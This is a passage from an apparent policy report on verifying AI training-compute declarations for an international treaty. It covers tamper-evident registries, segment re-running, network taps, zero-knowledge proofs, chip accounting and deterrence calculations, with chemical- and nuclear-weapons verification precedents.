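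If personal data gets into a sealed field anyway, Reilly proposes that the organisation destroy every copy of the value and its salt, then add a record of the erasure. The commitment stays in place, so all the later hashes still match, but nobody can open the commitment. Reilly warns that this can't remove copies already shown to others, and he knows of no jurisdiction that has settled whether it satisfies a legal duty to erase. He says in one passage that a value with few possibilities can still be guessed after erasure, but in another that nobody can guess it without the salt. The second claim is correct if the salt had 128 random bits and no copy of it survives.

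A dishonest developer could also use erasure as a pretext for destroying data. On the ninetieth day, it could destroy the salt for its compute figure and file an erasure record citing a legal obligation. In Reilly's format, the organisation decides whether the obligation applies. A treaty should therefore exclude compute, dates, chips and sites from erasure, at least until the developer has opened them. It should treat any earlier destruction of their salts as a refusal to open.

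## What would expose a false declaration, or a run never declared?

Even a perfect record can't show whether a declaration was true when it was filed. If the developer in the invented case declares 9×10^25 FLOP on the day it files, nobody will ever find an alteration, because the figure was false from the start. If the developer files nothing at all, the record will still be consistent.

The evidence has to come from outside the registry, but the registry still helps because it records the developer's claims before anyone checks them. The developer then can't change those claims once it knows what the checkers are asking.

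### Re-running part of a declared run

Training is a calculation, so a verifier with the same data, code and starting weights could repeat it and compare the results. Repeating all of it would cost as much as the original run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed repeating only parts of it. He adapted the method of Jia and colleagues, which other researchers had already managed to fool. In a registry, it could work like this:

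1. The developer saves checkpoints at intervals during training. It files their hashes, along with hashes of the data, code and settings.
2. The verifier then picks some segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints.
3. For each one, the developer supplies the first checkpoint and the data that followed it. The verifier checks both against the filed hashes.
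4. The verifier repeats the training from the first checkpoint and compares the result with the second.
5. If the difference is within an agreed tolerance, the segment passes.

No developer would hand its weights and data to a rival, so Shavit suggests doing all this on a cluster that both sides trust. The cluster would have no outside connection, and only the verdict would leave it.

Every declared run must also start from random weights that a publicly known generator produces from a short number. Without this rule, a developer could declare the last part of a long run as a run of its own, with a total below the threshold.

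*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added tests that use little enough compute to run on every segment. In this scheme, a hash of the whole dataset determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes one bit of the data it claims to have used, the order changes completely and no longer fits the checkpoints.

They also found that, for a short time after training on an example, a model predicts it a little better than examples it has never seen. A verifier can check for this effect by testing the next checkpoint on 1 per cent of the examples from each segment. If the effect is absent, the model probably didn't train on those examples at that point.

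These tests use about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the training run, not counting any re-running. In the invented case, that is 4×10^24 FLOP, which would take a neutral cluster of 1,000 similar chips almost four months.

Choi and colleagues tried the tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and made several kinds of false record for it. The tests flagged invented checkpoints and segments with less data than recorded. Re-running exposed segments with extra data, although a modest amount in a few segments would go undetected. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training this model took 6.5×10^18 FLOP, about 46 million times less than the run in the invented case. The memory effect became clearer in larger models, up to a billion parameters, which is encouraging, but those models are still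 far smaller than frontier models.

The rule about data order doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training material during training. This is a problem for a registry, since New York's law counts reinforcement learning towards a model's total. Allen and colleagues still list how to check training by challenge and re-running without much overhead as an open research question.

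### How many segments to check

Suppose a share *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *s* of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on an honest segment, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

```
1 − (1 − f)^s
```

If 1 per cent of the segments are false, 300 checks find one with 95 per cent probability. Cankaya, a researcher who works on monitoring data centres, gives more results in a working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*:

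| Share that is false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 99.996% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |

The total number of segments doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well for a million segments as for ten thousand. But the compute those checks take depends heavily on the length of each segment. If the developer saved 1,000 checkpoints, re-running 300 segments would take 9×10^25 FLOP, as much as it claimed for the entire run. With 100,000 checkpoints, 300 checks would take 9×10^23 FLOP.

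But checkpoints take up a lot of space. One copy of the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters is about 810 gigabytes, so 100,000 copies would fill 81 petabytes. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer save fewer checkpoints. When the verifier picks a segment between two of them, the developer repeats that segment on its own machines and saves checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier then picks one of the shorter segments, and the process repeats until the segment is small enough for the verifier to re-run.

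A declaration may also be false in only one segment. If one segment in 1,000 is false, checking 300 at random has only about a one in four chance of finding it. The tests that take little compute matter most here, because they cover every segment. For instance, an unusually large change in the weights between two checkpoints is a good reason to re-run that segment first.

### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

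All these percentages hold only if a check always detects a false segment and never flags an honest one. Neither is true of ordinary training, because chips round their results. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 plus 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the chip subtracts first, the answer is 1. Chips often add long lists of numbers in whatever order they become available, so the results of two honest runs of the same training gradually diverge.

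The verifier therefore has to allow some difference. If it allows so much that it recognises only half of the false segments it checks, the 95 per cent falls to 78 per cent, and getting back to 95 per cent takes about 600 checks.

If a check allows for too little error, honest developers will be falsely accused. If 1 per cent of honest segments fail by accident, an honest developer has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one of 300 checks, and will fail three on average. A developer that falsified 1 per cent of its segments would fail about six. That difference is too small to justify accusing a state of breaking a treaty.

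Making training repeat exactly would be better. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent on eight chips. Exact repetition is harder when several chips share the work of a single layer. In that case, the settings that make communication between the chips repeatable reduce its speed by 64 to 89 per cent.

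People disagree about how practical this would be across a whole industry. Cankaya argues that exact repetition mainly requires good records of the chip type, the software versions, how the work was divided between chips, and how many examples were processed at once. One commenter on his draft objected that a single unpredictable software component is enough to prevent exact repetition, and that any update could introduce one. The commenter accepted Cankaya's argument for inference (running a finished model) but not for training. Cankaya himself would probably start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready.

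Faulty hardware would remain a problem even with perfect software. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a rate of one silent error for every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. The run in the invented case used 209 million chip-hours, so it would contain about 2,000 to 20,000 wrong results that nobody intended. Telling these errors from deliberate changes is one of the problems they leave open.

### Recording traffic at the edge of a data centre

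The checkpoints, the data and their hashes all come from the developer, so a verifier would like some evidence that doesn't. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a network tap on every link between a data centre's chips and the outside world:

1. The tap intercepts each packet of data, removes optional details from its header, and sends it on at a fixed rhythm.
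2. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends the verifier only the hashes.
3. A passive glass splitter gives the data centre's owner a copy of everything the verifier receives. The owner can then confirm that no secrets are leaving.
4. The owner keeps the traffic itself.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes. The owner takes the matching traffic to a secure facility, which repeats the computation that supposedly produced it.

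An owner fails the check if it can't produce traffic that matches a hash, whatever the reason. The same sampling formula applies to traffic and segments.

The tap would help a registry because it records hashes while the work is under way. A developer that later invents a smaller training run would have to make it fit the traffic it has already sent.

Cankaya and colleagues designed the tap mainly for data centres that answer customers' requests. Monitoring training would need either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster links between the chips. A tap at the edge also makes it difficult to get the model from a forbidden run out, but doesn't stop the run itself.

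Nobody has built the device yet. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, more than 2,500 times as much. But the components exist, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration. They accept that some hidden communication would remain possible, and researchers also study how to defeat checks of this kind.

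### Proving a run without revealing it

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer wouldn't have to hand over its weights or data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every step of training from proofs that certify only some property of the result. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes the second kind. The developer commits to its finished weights, publishes the model's architecture, and proves that the weights reach a claimed score on a set of test texts.

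A proof about the result can require little computation because the amount doesn't depend on the number of training steps. For the same reason, it does little to verify a declared compute figure. The developer could prove its model's score honestly and still declare 9×10^25 FLOP instead of 3×10^26.

Proofs of every step would be more useful, but Baker and colleagues estimated that they would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claimed that a different design would add only 2 to 10 per cent to the developer's costs:

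1. Before training, the developer commits to its data, its starting weights and a private description of one training step.
2. During training, its chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. Separately, taps hash the messages that pass between servers.
3. The auditor picks a step and some of the numbers computed in it.
4. The developer repeats the step on ordinary chips, then proves that the chosen numbers follow from the ones it committed to earlier.

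The saving comes from step 4, because the proof covers only a sample. If 1 per cent of the numbers in a result are wrong, a sample of 4,605 misses all of them about once in 10^20 attempts. The proof also follows the chip's rounding, whereas earlier systems proved a slightly different calculation in whole numbers.

The design includes a cap on total operations, which is close to what a compute registry needs. The developer states the cap in advance, and the proof for each step adds that step's operations to a running total. No valid proof exists once the total passes the cap. But the total includes only the steps that the developer puts in the chain, so a developer that ends the chain at 9×10^25 operations and continues training somewhere else still has valid proofs for everything it declared.

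The 2 to 10 per cent covers the developer's work during training, but not producing the proofs. By the design's own estimates, proving one full step for a model with 405 billion parameters would take 1,024 chips about seven hours, so 300 steps would take them 90 days. A single layer would take three and a half minutes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect verification to use less than 1 per cent of the training budget, so most challenges would have to cover much less than a whole step.

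Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have measured how much exact repetition and hashing slow down training on small systems, but the complete design has not been built. Nor has anyone produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to change each weight, for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. If that is impossible, they say they would have to redesign the protocol. They list 13 open problems and think a usable prototype could be ready in about three years.

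The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training spread over several sites, and traffic between chips inside one server. It doesn't yet cover "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Several of the largest recent models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are of this type, so for now the proofs would miss many of the runs a treaty would target.

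### Trusting what a chip reports about itself

Some designs rely on evidence from the chip itself. In hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about what it is running. Shavit proposes that each chip pause at random moments, about once every ten days, and save a signed hash of the model weights in its memory. If an inspector later found that hash, the developer would have to show a training run that produced those weights.

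The developer would have to do this for small runs too. A hash of one chip's share of the weights doesn't show whether the model was large or small, so the developer would need to keep records of every job whose traces might be found.

All this depends on the chips' signing keys staying secret, because a developer that extracted one could sign a false log of what the chip had been doing. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can bypass the protections on a key, so he relies on inspectors to find the damage that this usually leaves on the chip.

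Inspectors might not notice if the manufacturer had helped. Chips accept only software that the manufacturer has signed, and the manufacturer could secretly sign a version that doesn't keep the log. A few companies make nearly all of these chips, and states are unlikely to trust a rival's companies not to do this. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

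Cankaya instead proposes that at least three computers repeat each check. The developer's side trusts one, the verifier's side trusts another, and a third party trusts the third. The computers come from different suppliers, and a verdict is issued only if all three agree. As in a three-member ledger that requires every signature, one compromised machine can block a verdict but can't produce a false one. Cankaya would treat a disagreement as grounds for an investigation.

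In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the taps between servers could be separate devices that the auditor owns, or network cards that sign their own reports. The cards could be in use sooner because many clusters already have them, but they give weaker protection against a state. The team estimates that designing, making and certifying new verification chips would take six to ten years.

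### Accounting for every chip

Even a flawless check on declared runs can't find a run that nobody declared. For that, verifiers have to start with the hardware and ask what each chip was doing. In 90 days, at the speed and utilisation given earlier, the 100,000 chips in the invented case can perform:

```
100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 = 3.1×10^26 FLOP
```

If verifiers can explain 95 per cent of the chip-hours, the other 5 per cent could have gone into an undeclared run of about 1.6×10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold of 10^25 but well below New York's 10^26.

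The same 5 per cent is much more serious for a larger stock of chips:

| Chips | Total in 90 days (FLOP) | Unexplained 5% (FLOP) | Share of chip-hours that could hide 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.1×10^26 | 1.6×10^25 | 32% |
| 1 million | 3.1×10^27 | 1.6×10^26 | 3.2% |
| 10 million | 3.1×10^28 | 1.6×10^27 | 0.32% |

An agreement should therefore limit the unexplained total in FLOP, not as a percentage, and add it up across periods. A developer with 100,000 chips and 5 per cent unexplained would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 19 months, and a run can last that long. Ten such developers working together could reach it within the 90 days. To address this sort of collusion, Shavit proposes treating all the chips in the world as one stock.

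Some gap is hard to avoid because the same chips also do other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish that work from training and expected that some chips would have to be exempt from logging.

Accounting can also expose a false entry. In the invented case, the developer has to change another figure to match the declared 9×10^25. If it declares only 30,000 chips, the other 70,000 are unaccounted for during the 87 days. If it declares only 26 days, all 100,000 chips are unaccounted for during the remaining 61.

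A developer that declares a utilisation of 12 per cent instead of 40 can account for every chip-hour and still understate the total compute. To check, a verifier could re-run a segment on the same number and type of chips and time it. If the segment finishes in less than a third of the declared time, utilisation was much higher than the developer declared. Cankaya also proposes comparing the results of such re-runs with what the hardware could have produced in the time.

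### Chips and runs outside the account

The calculation depends on the number of chips, which a developer could also lie about. One commenter on Cankaya's draft pointed out that the system fails if a government and its companies can build a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed, and thinks the solution is more political than technical.

Supply-chain records are the best starting point because very few factories make advanced chips. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in 2023 that could make the necessary kind. Monitors could count the chips leaving each factory, and each company that handled the chips afterwards would be responsible for any that went missing. A directory would then record who owned each chip and be updated whenever one was sold or scrapped. It would need the same protection as the registry of training runs, since a state that could secretly delete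 100,000 chips from it could use them as it liked.

A directory started today would miss chips that already exist. In 2023, when there were far fewer chips than now, Shavit wrote that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands, that many lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them.

Inspectors would check the directory by asking to see randomly chosen chips. They would compare each chip's serial number with the directory, read its log, and look for signs of tampering. This could happen at the data centre, or the owner could send the chip to a neutral site. If 100,000 of the world's 10 million chips (1 per cent) took part in a forbidden run, 300 inspections would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, provided that each chip had kept a trace of the run.

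Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine each year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within a month of its end, allowing for chips that kept no trace. For a run of 1.3×10^26 FLOP, they would need to examine about 60 chips a year from a stock of 100,000, or 6,000 from a stock of 10 million. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, they would need about 232,000 inspections a year if the world had 10 million faster chips.

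At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The guarantee applies fully only to runs that reach twice the limit, because a hash saved before a run reaches the limit doesn't show a violation. The figures also depend on Shavit's guesses about the number and speed of chips.

Random inspections can't find a chip that isn't in the directory. To find a hidden data centre, verifiers would have to rely on intelligence agencies or on people who work there. A whistleblower can report a site that has no taps, or a run on chips that aren't in the directory.

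Suppose 300 people know about a secret run and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The sampling formula gives a 95 per cent chance that at least one does. But the formula applies only if they decide independently, and a government that threatens one will probably threaten all of them. In a state that punishes leaks severely, the real chance could be close to zero.

A whistleblower could be mistaken or lying, so their claim would also need confirmation. If they supplied a checkpoint, a verifier could hash it and look for the hash in the registry's declarations. A match would show that the developer had declared the checkpoint. If there were no match, the verifier would have a reason to ask for an inspection.

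The agreement would have to give its members the right to inspect undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains such a right, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that no state has ever used it.

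## What would altering the same declaration cost under each design?

The developer in the invented case can sign a new declaration of 9×10^25 FLOP to replace its 90-day-old one of 3×10^26. What else it needs depends on the registry's design.

In the table, there are ten witnesses or validators, with a quorum of seven, and every honest witness has signed a head that covers the original entry. The proof-of-work chain uses Bitcoin's puzzle and pays its miners $10 million a year. The anchored log accepts a declaration only if its anchor is dated within a day of filing. Asterisks mark illustrative figures.

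| Design | What the developer must control | Cost of the attack | Who would notice | Yearly running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary database with one operator | One administrator | $100,000* | Nobody, unless someone kept a signed copy | $10,000* |
| Log without witnesses | The operator and its signing key | $100,000* | Anyone with a log head from between the filing and the alteration | $10,000* |
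| Log with seven of ten witnesses | The operator's signing key and seven witnesses | $70 million* | The three honest witnesses, once they see the new head, and anyone with an old head | $114,000* |
| Ledger with ten validators | Seven validators | $70 million* | The three honest validators, and anyone with an old copy | $104,000* |
| Proof-of-work chain run only for the registry | About 90 times the power of the chain's miners, for a day | $2.5 million* | Anyone with an old copy | $10 million* |
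| Log anchored in Bitcoin | The operator's signing key, and twice the power of Bitcoin's honest miners for 90 days | $41 billion to $131 billion | Everyone who uses Bitcoin, and anyone with an old log head | $10,600* |

The attack costs assume $100,000 to bribe an administrator and $10 million for the cooperation of each witness or validator. Nobody publishes such prices.

A developer that prepared two versions of the declaration from the start would need only four dishonest validators, or the operator and four dishonest witnesses. With the anchored log, it would need only the operator, unless the members insist on a single sequence of anchors.

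### Running costs

The server costs in the table come from a public log of website certificates run by Valsorda's company, Geomys. *The Tuscolo Static CT log* (Valsorda, 2025) reports that Geomys pays £7,760 ($10,350) a year to run it. That covers £500 a month for space, bandwidth and support, plus a £5,250 server, apparently spread over three years. The log receives every certificate that Let's Encrypt issues, yet it needs only two processor cores and 300 megabytes of memory (Valsorda, 2026, *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats*). A registry with a few hundred entries would need less.

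Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) cites Valsorda's figure but warns that its own logs may cost more. Older designs did cost more. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* quotes Let's Encrypt as saying its earlier logs cost "approaching seven figures" a year. MerkleMap disputes this and thinks $100,000 to $200,000 should have been enough.

The table assumes one such server for each of the ten validators and eleven for a log with ten witnesses. This overstates the cost of the witnesses, which do much less work. Anchoring adds about $200 a year in fees.

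Staff would cost far more than servers. Valsorda estimates in *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* that one person working office hours can probably keep a certificate log running well enough, because the rules allow nearly 22 hours of downtime every three months. Rival states would also want guards and people to look after the keys. If each of ten states employed five people at $150,000 a year, wages would come to $7.5 million a year, about 70 times the cost of the validators' servers.

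*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that monitoring should cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it covers, and ideally less than 1 per cent. The developer's chips are worth $3 billion, so 1 per cent is $30 million. All six designs cost less than that, but the proof-of-work chain does so only because its budget is far below the $4 billion a year needed to protect it against a $1 billion alteration.

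### Why the price of an attack misleads

Altering the declaration costs 25 times as much on the registry's own proof-of-work chain as in a log without witnesses, but the chain costs about a thousand times as much to run. In both designs, someone can prove that the record changed only if an old copy or log head was kept.

The prices for witnesses and validators are even less informative, because a friendly government might lend its key for free and a hostile one might refuse any sum.

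The developer could also declare 9×10^25 from the start, an option that isn't in the table and costs nothing extra under any of the six designs. Once altering a record is harder than lying in it, making alteration even harder adds little protection. As for catching the lie, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that rules on data-centre computation aren't verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort.

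The price of an attack also leaves out any punishment the attacker faces afterwards. Budish compares Bitcoin to a bank that relies entirely on guards, with as many outside a local branch as outside Fort Knox. Someone who robs an ordinary bank also risks arrest and prison. One police force can protect many banks if robbers don't attack them all at once, and the threat of prison deters would-be robbers without the courts having to try them. The members of a registry could likewise share one team of investigators and one set of penalties for every declaration.

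### The deterrence condition

Falsifying a declaration pays only if:

```
G  >  C + p × L
```

G is the gain, C is the direct cost of the attack, p is the chance of detection, and L is the loss if caught. The table lists only C.

The rest of the condition matters for a covert adversary, the term *Security Against Covert Adversaries* uses for a participant that will cheat in any way it can but doesn't want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell think this describes many businesses, politicians and diplomats. Cryptographers usually assume instead either that participants follow the rules while trying to learn each other's secrets, or that they will do anything at all.

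Their protocols guarantee that honest parties will detect any attempt to cheat with at least a chosen probability, called the deterrence factor, but don't prevent cheating. In their main example, two parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. One party prepares the scrambled calculation twice, and the other opens one copy at random to check it. A party who tampers with one copy has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, and using ten copies raises that to 90 per cent. Under the weakest version of their definition, the two-copy method takes only twice the work of a protocol that assumes everybody follows the rules.

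The guarantee applies to each attempt at cheating, not to each use of the protocol, so someone who cheats in one of every hundred uses can be caught in at most one of every hundred, however good the checks are. Aumann and Lindell also require the protocol itself to detect cheating, because evidence doesn't deter anyone if nobody examines it. For example, governments could hold conflicting log heads and never compare them.

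### A cheap attack that doesn't pay

In a log without witnesses, the alteration costs only $100,000. Suppose that hiding the run is worth $1 billion to the developer, and that getting caught would cost it $5 billion: $3 billion because the other members would shut down its chips, and $2 billion in lost business. Ten states keep log heads, and each has a 50 per cent chance of checking them against the current log within a year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9 per cent. With these illustrative figures:

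```
C + p × L  =  $0.0001 billion + 0.999 × $5 billion  ≈  $5 billion
```

That is five times the gain, so the alteration doesn't pay, even if the developer keeps the whole $1 billion after getting caught.

The bribe costs the same in an ordinary database. But if there is only a 5 per cent chance that someone kept a copy and compares it with the database, the expected loss falls to $250 million, and the developer gains about $750 million on average.

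The break-even chance of detection is 20 per cent. A single state that checks half the time would therefore deter the developer.

The same reasoning applies to re-running segments of a training run. If 1 per cent of the segments are false, a verifier needs about 300 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one, but only 23 for a 20 per cent chance. Relying on 23 checks would be unwise, because nobody knows what a false declaration is worth to a rival. If it were worth $4 billion, the break-even chance of detection would be 80 per cent, and the verifier would need 161 checks.

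### When the threat of detection fails

A state may stop caring whether it is caught, perhaps because it has already decided to leave the agreement. L then falls to zero, and altering a log without witnesses costs only the bribe. Defeating a Bitcoin anchor would still cost tens of billions of dollars. But such a state has little reason to alter an old record secretly, because it can openly refuse to cooperate.

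The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* says that North Korea filed its first declaration of nuclear material in May 1992, and that inspectors soon found that the declared plutonium didn't match their analysis of the country's nuclear waste. They asked to see two sites. According to a United Nations account, American satellite images had shown two undeclared buildings disguised with trees and other camouflage. North Korea called them military installations and in 1993 rejected a formal demand for a special inspection. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* says that a decade later the agency still couldn't verify the 1992 declaration, and that North Korea had disabled surveillance measures at its facilities.

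Penalties can also be too small to deter false statements. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first materially false statement of the kinds the state's law covers. A developer that gained $1 billion from such a statement would still keep about $999 million, even if it were certain to be caught.

Exposing a false declaration doesn't always undo what the developer gained from it. If the developer declared a lower figure to keep a licence, the authorities can withdraw the licence. If it wanted time to finish a forbidden model, it will still have the model after they catch it, and a copy of the weights may fit on a single disk.

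Suppose the chance of detection is 90 per cent and the direct cost of altering the declaration is negligible. A penalty of about $111 million is enough to deter a developer that would forfeit its $1 billion gain when caught. If the developer would keep the gain, the penalty has to be about $1.1 billion, ten times as much. Early detection may reduce the penalty needed, because it may stop a run before the model is finished.

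### Fault, theft or intent

These calculations assume that a mismatch leads to a penalty. If the developer could pass off nine out of ten mismatches as faults, its chance of punishment would fall from 99.9 per cent to 10 per cent, and the alteration would be worthwhile. *A system overview* cites the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons as a warning against making accusations too readily.

A one-bit error ended the Yeti 2022 certificate log. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, announced that Chrome would stop relying on the log but stressed that there was no evidence that DigiCert, its operator, was to blame. Ordinary maintenance can also look like fraud. Valsorda points out that restoring a log from a backup returns it to an earlier state, which would look to a witness as if somebody had removed entries.

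Theft can be just as hard to establish. When an attacker broke into DigiCert's Log Server 2 in May 2020, the company doubted that the signing key had been taken but couldn't rule it out. In *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, Rowley (2020) said the company had decided to assume the key was stolen, and proposed distrusting everything after the last log head known to be good.

Chrome chose a slightly later cut-off, although this left about a day in which a thief could have signed false receipts that Chrome would count. O'Brien explained that an earlier date would have penalised websites that had done nothing wrong and would have added no protection, because every certificate also needed a receipt from another log. Chrome could deal with the log without deciding whether anyone had misused the key. A registry's members could repair their record in the same way, but they can't fairly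 impose a $5 billion penalty without knowing who was responsible.

Asharov and Orlandi extended the covert-adversary model so that a party that detects cheating also receives a certificate that convinces outsiders, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. Two conflicting signed log heads are nearly such a certificate, but they show only that someone used the key, not who used it.

Because of that uncertainty, the developer can alter the declaration and, if caught, claim that thieves took both its own key and the operator's. It then accepts the original figure and pays no penalty. Even with 99.9 per cent detection, the one in a thousand chance of gaining $1 billion is worth $1 million, ten times the bribe.

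The members should therefore impose a fixed charge on any party whose key signed a false entry, no matter who used the key. In this example, $10 million would be more than enough. The charge would be hard on a genuine victim of theft, but it would also give everyone a reason to guard their keys.

### Agreed steps for an investigation

*A system overview* asks what procedure both sides would accept, and leaves the details open. One possibility, with illustrative deadlines, is:

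1. Within a day, every member saves its log heads, declarations and signatures, and the operator stops adding entries. The members treat everything after the last undisputed head as provisional.
2. Within a week, at least three members recompute the tree on their own machines. If a hardware fault explains the mismatch, they record it as a fault and the operator starts a new log.
3. The developer says in writing which figure is correct, before the other members show it their copies. It also hands over its training logs.
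4. The developer and the operator let investigators examine the systems that held their keys. Both replace their keys, whatever the investigators find.
5. Within 60 days, inspectors check the chips and re-run part of the training at a neutral site.
6. Within 90 days, a panel from states outside both blocs decides between fault, theft and intent. If a party refuses to take part in any step, the panel treats the refusal as a breach.

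In the invented case, the second step would rule out a fault almost immediately, because a flipped bit can't produce a validly signed declaration in which both the total and the number of chips have changed.

The remaining explanations are that the developer altered the declaration deliberately or that someone stole its keys. The developer benefits from the lower figure, but a rival could have stolen the keys to frame it. If the developer confirms 3×10^26, the operator restores that figure and the panel decides whether anything more than the fixed charge is due. If the developer insists on 9×10^25, the inspectors can check that claim against the chips and the training logs.

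### Syria's disputed declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation destroyed the declared chemicals. But the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks such declarations, has reported 26 unresolved issues with Syria's declaration since 2014, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

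The dispute then stalled. The United Nations' *Syria's Chemical Weapons Declaration Still Inaccurate, Unfinished* describes a Security Council meeting in July 2023, almost ten years after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW had been unable to arrange another round of consultations and was still waiting for an explanation of a controlled chemical that inspectors had detected at a research centre in 2018.

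The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time it had done this to any member. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) describes the suspension as punishment for Syria's repeated use of toxic gas. The threat of losing a vote probably meant little to a government willing to use such weapons.

The deadlock broke only after rebels overthrew President Bashar Assad in December 2024 and the new government promised to open the sites and destroy what remained. By January 2026, information given to the OPCW suggested that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found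 in Syria* (2026).

In June, Syria corrected the declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and the hidden munitions. It regained its voting rights on 9 July, 19 months after Assad's fall, so the new government also bore part of the penalty for the old one's conduct. In August, inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs. Defence24's September account lists seven of the 26 issues as resolved and 19 as open.

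Syria's 2013 declaration was incomplete, but it gave inspectors a fixed claim to test, and they found problems within about a year. Confirming what Syria had hidden took another twelve years.

Missing evidence is still a problem. In Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, Syria's foreign minister complains that Assad's government hid or destroyed records of the programme. If Syria had been required to file hashes of those records in 2013, investigators still couldn't read the destroyed ones, but they would know how many were missing.
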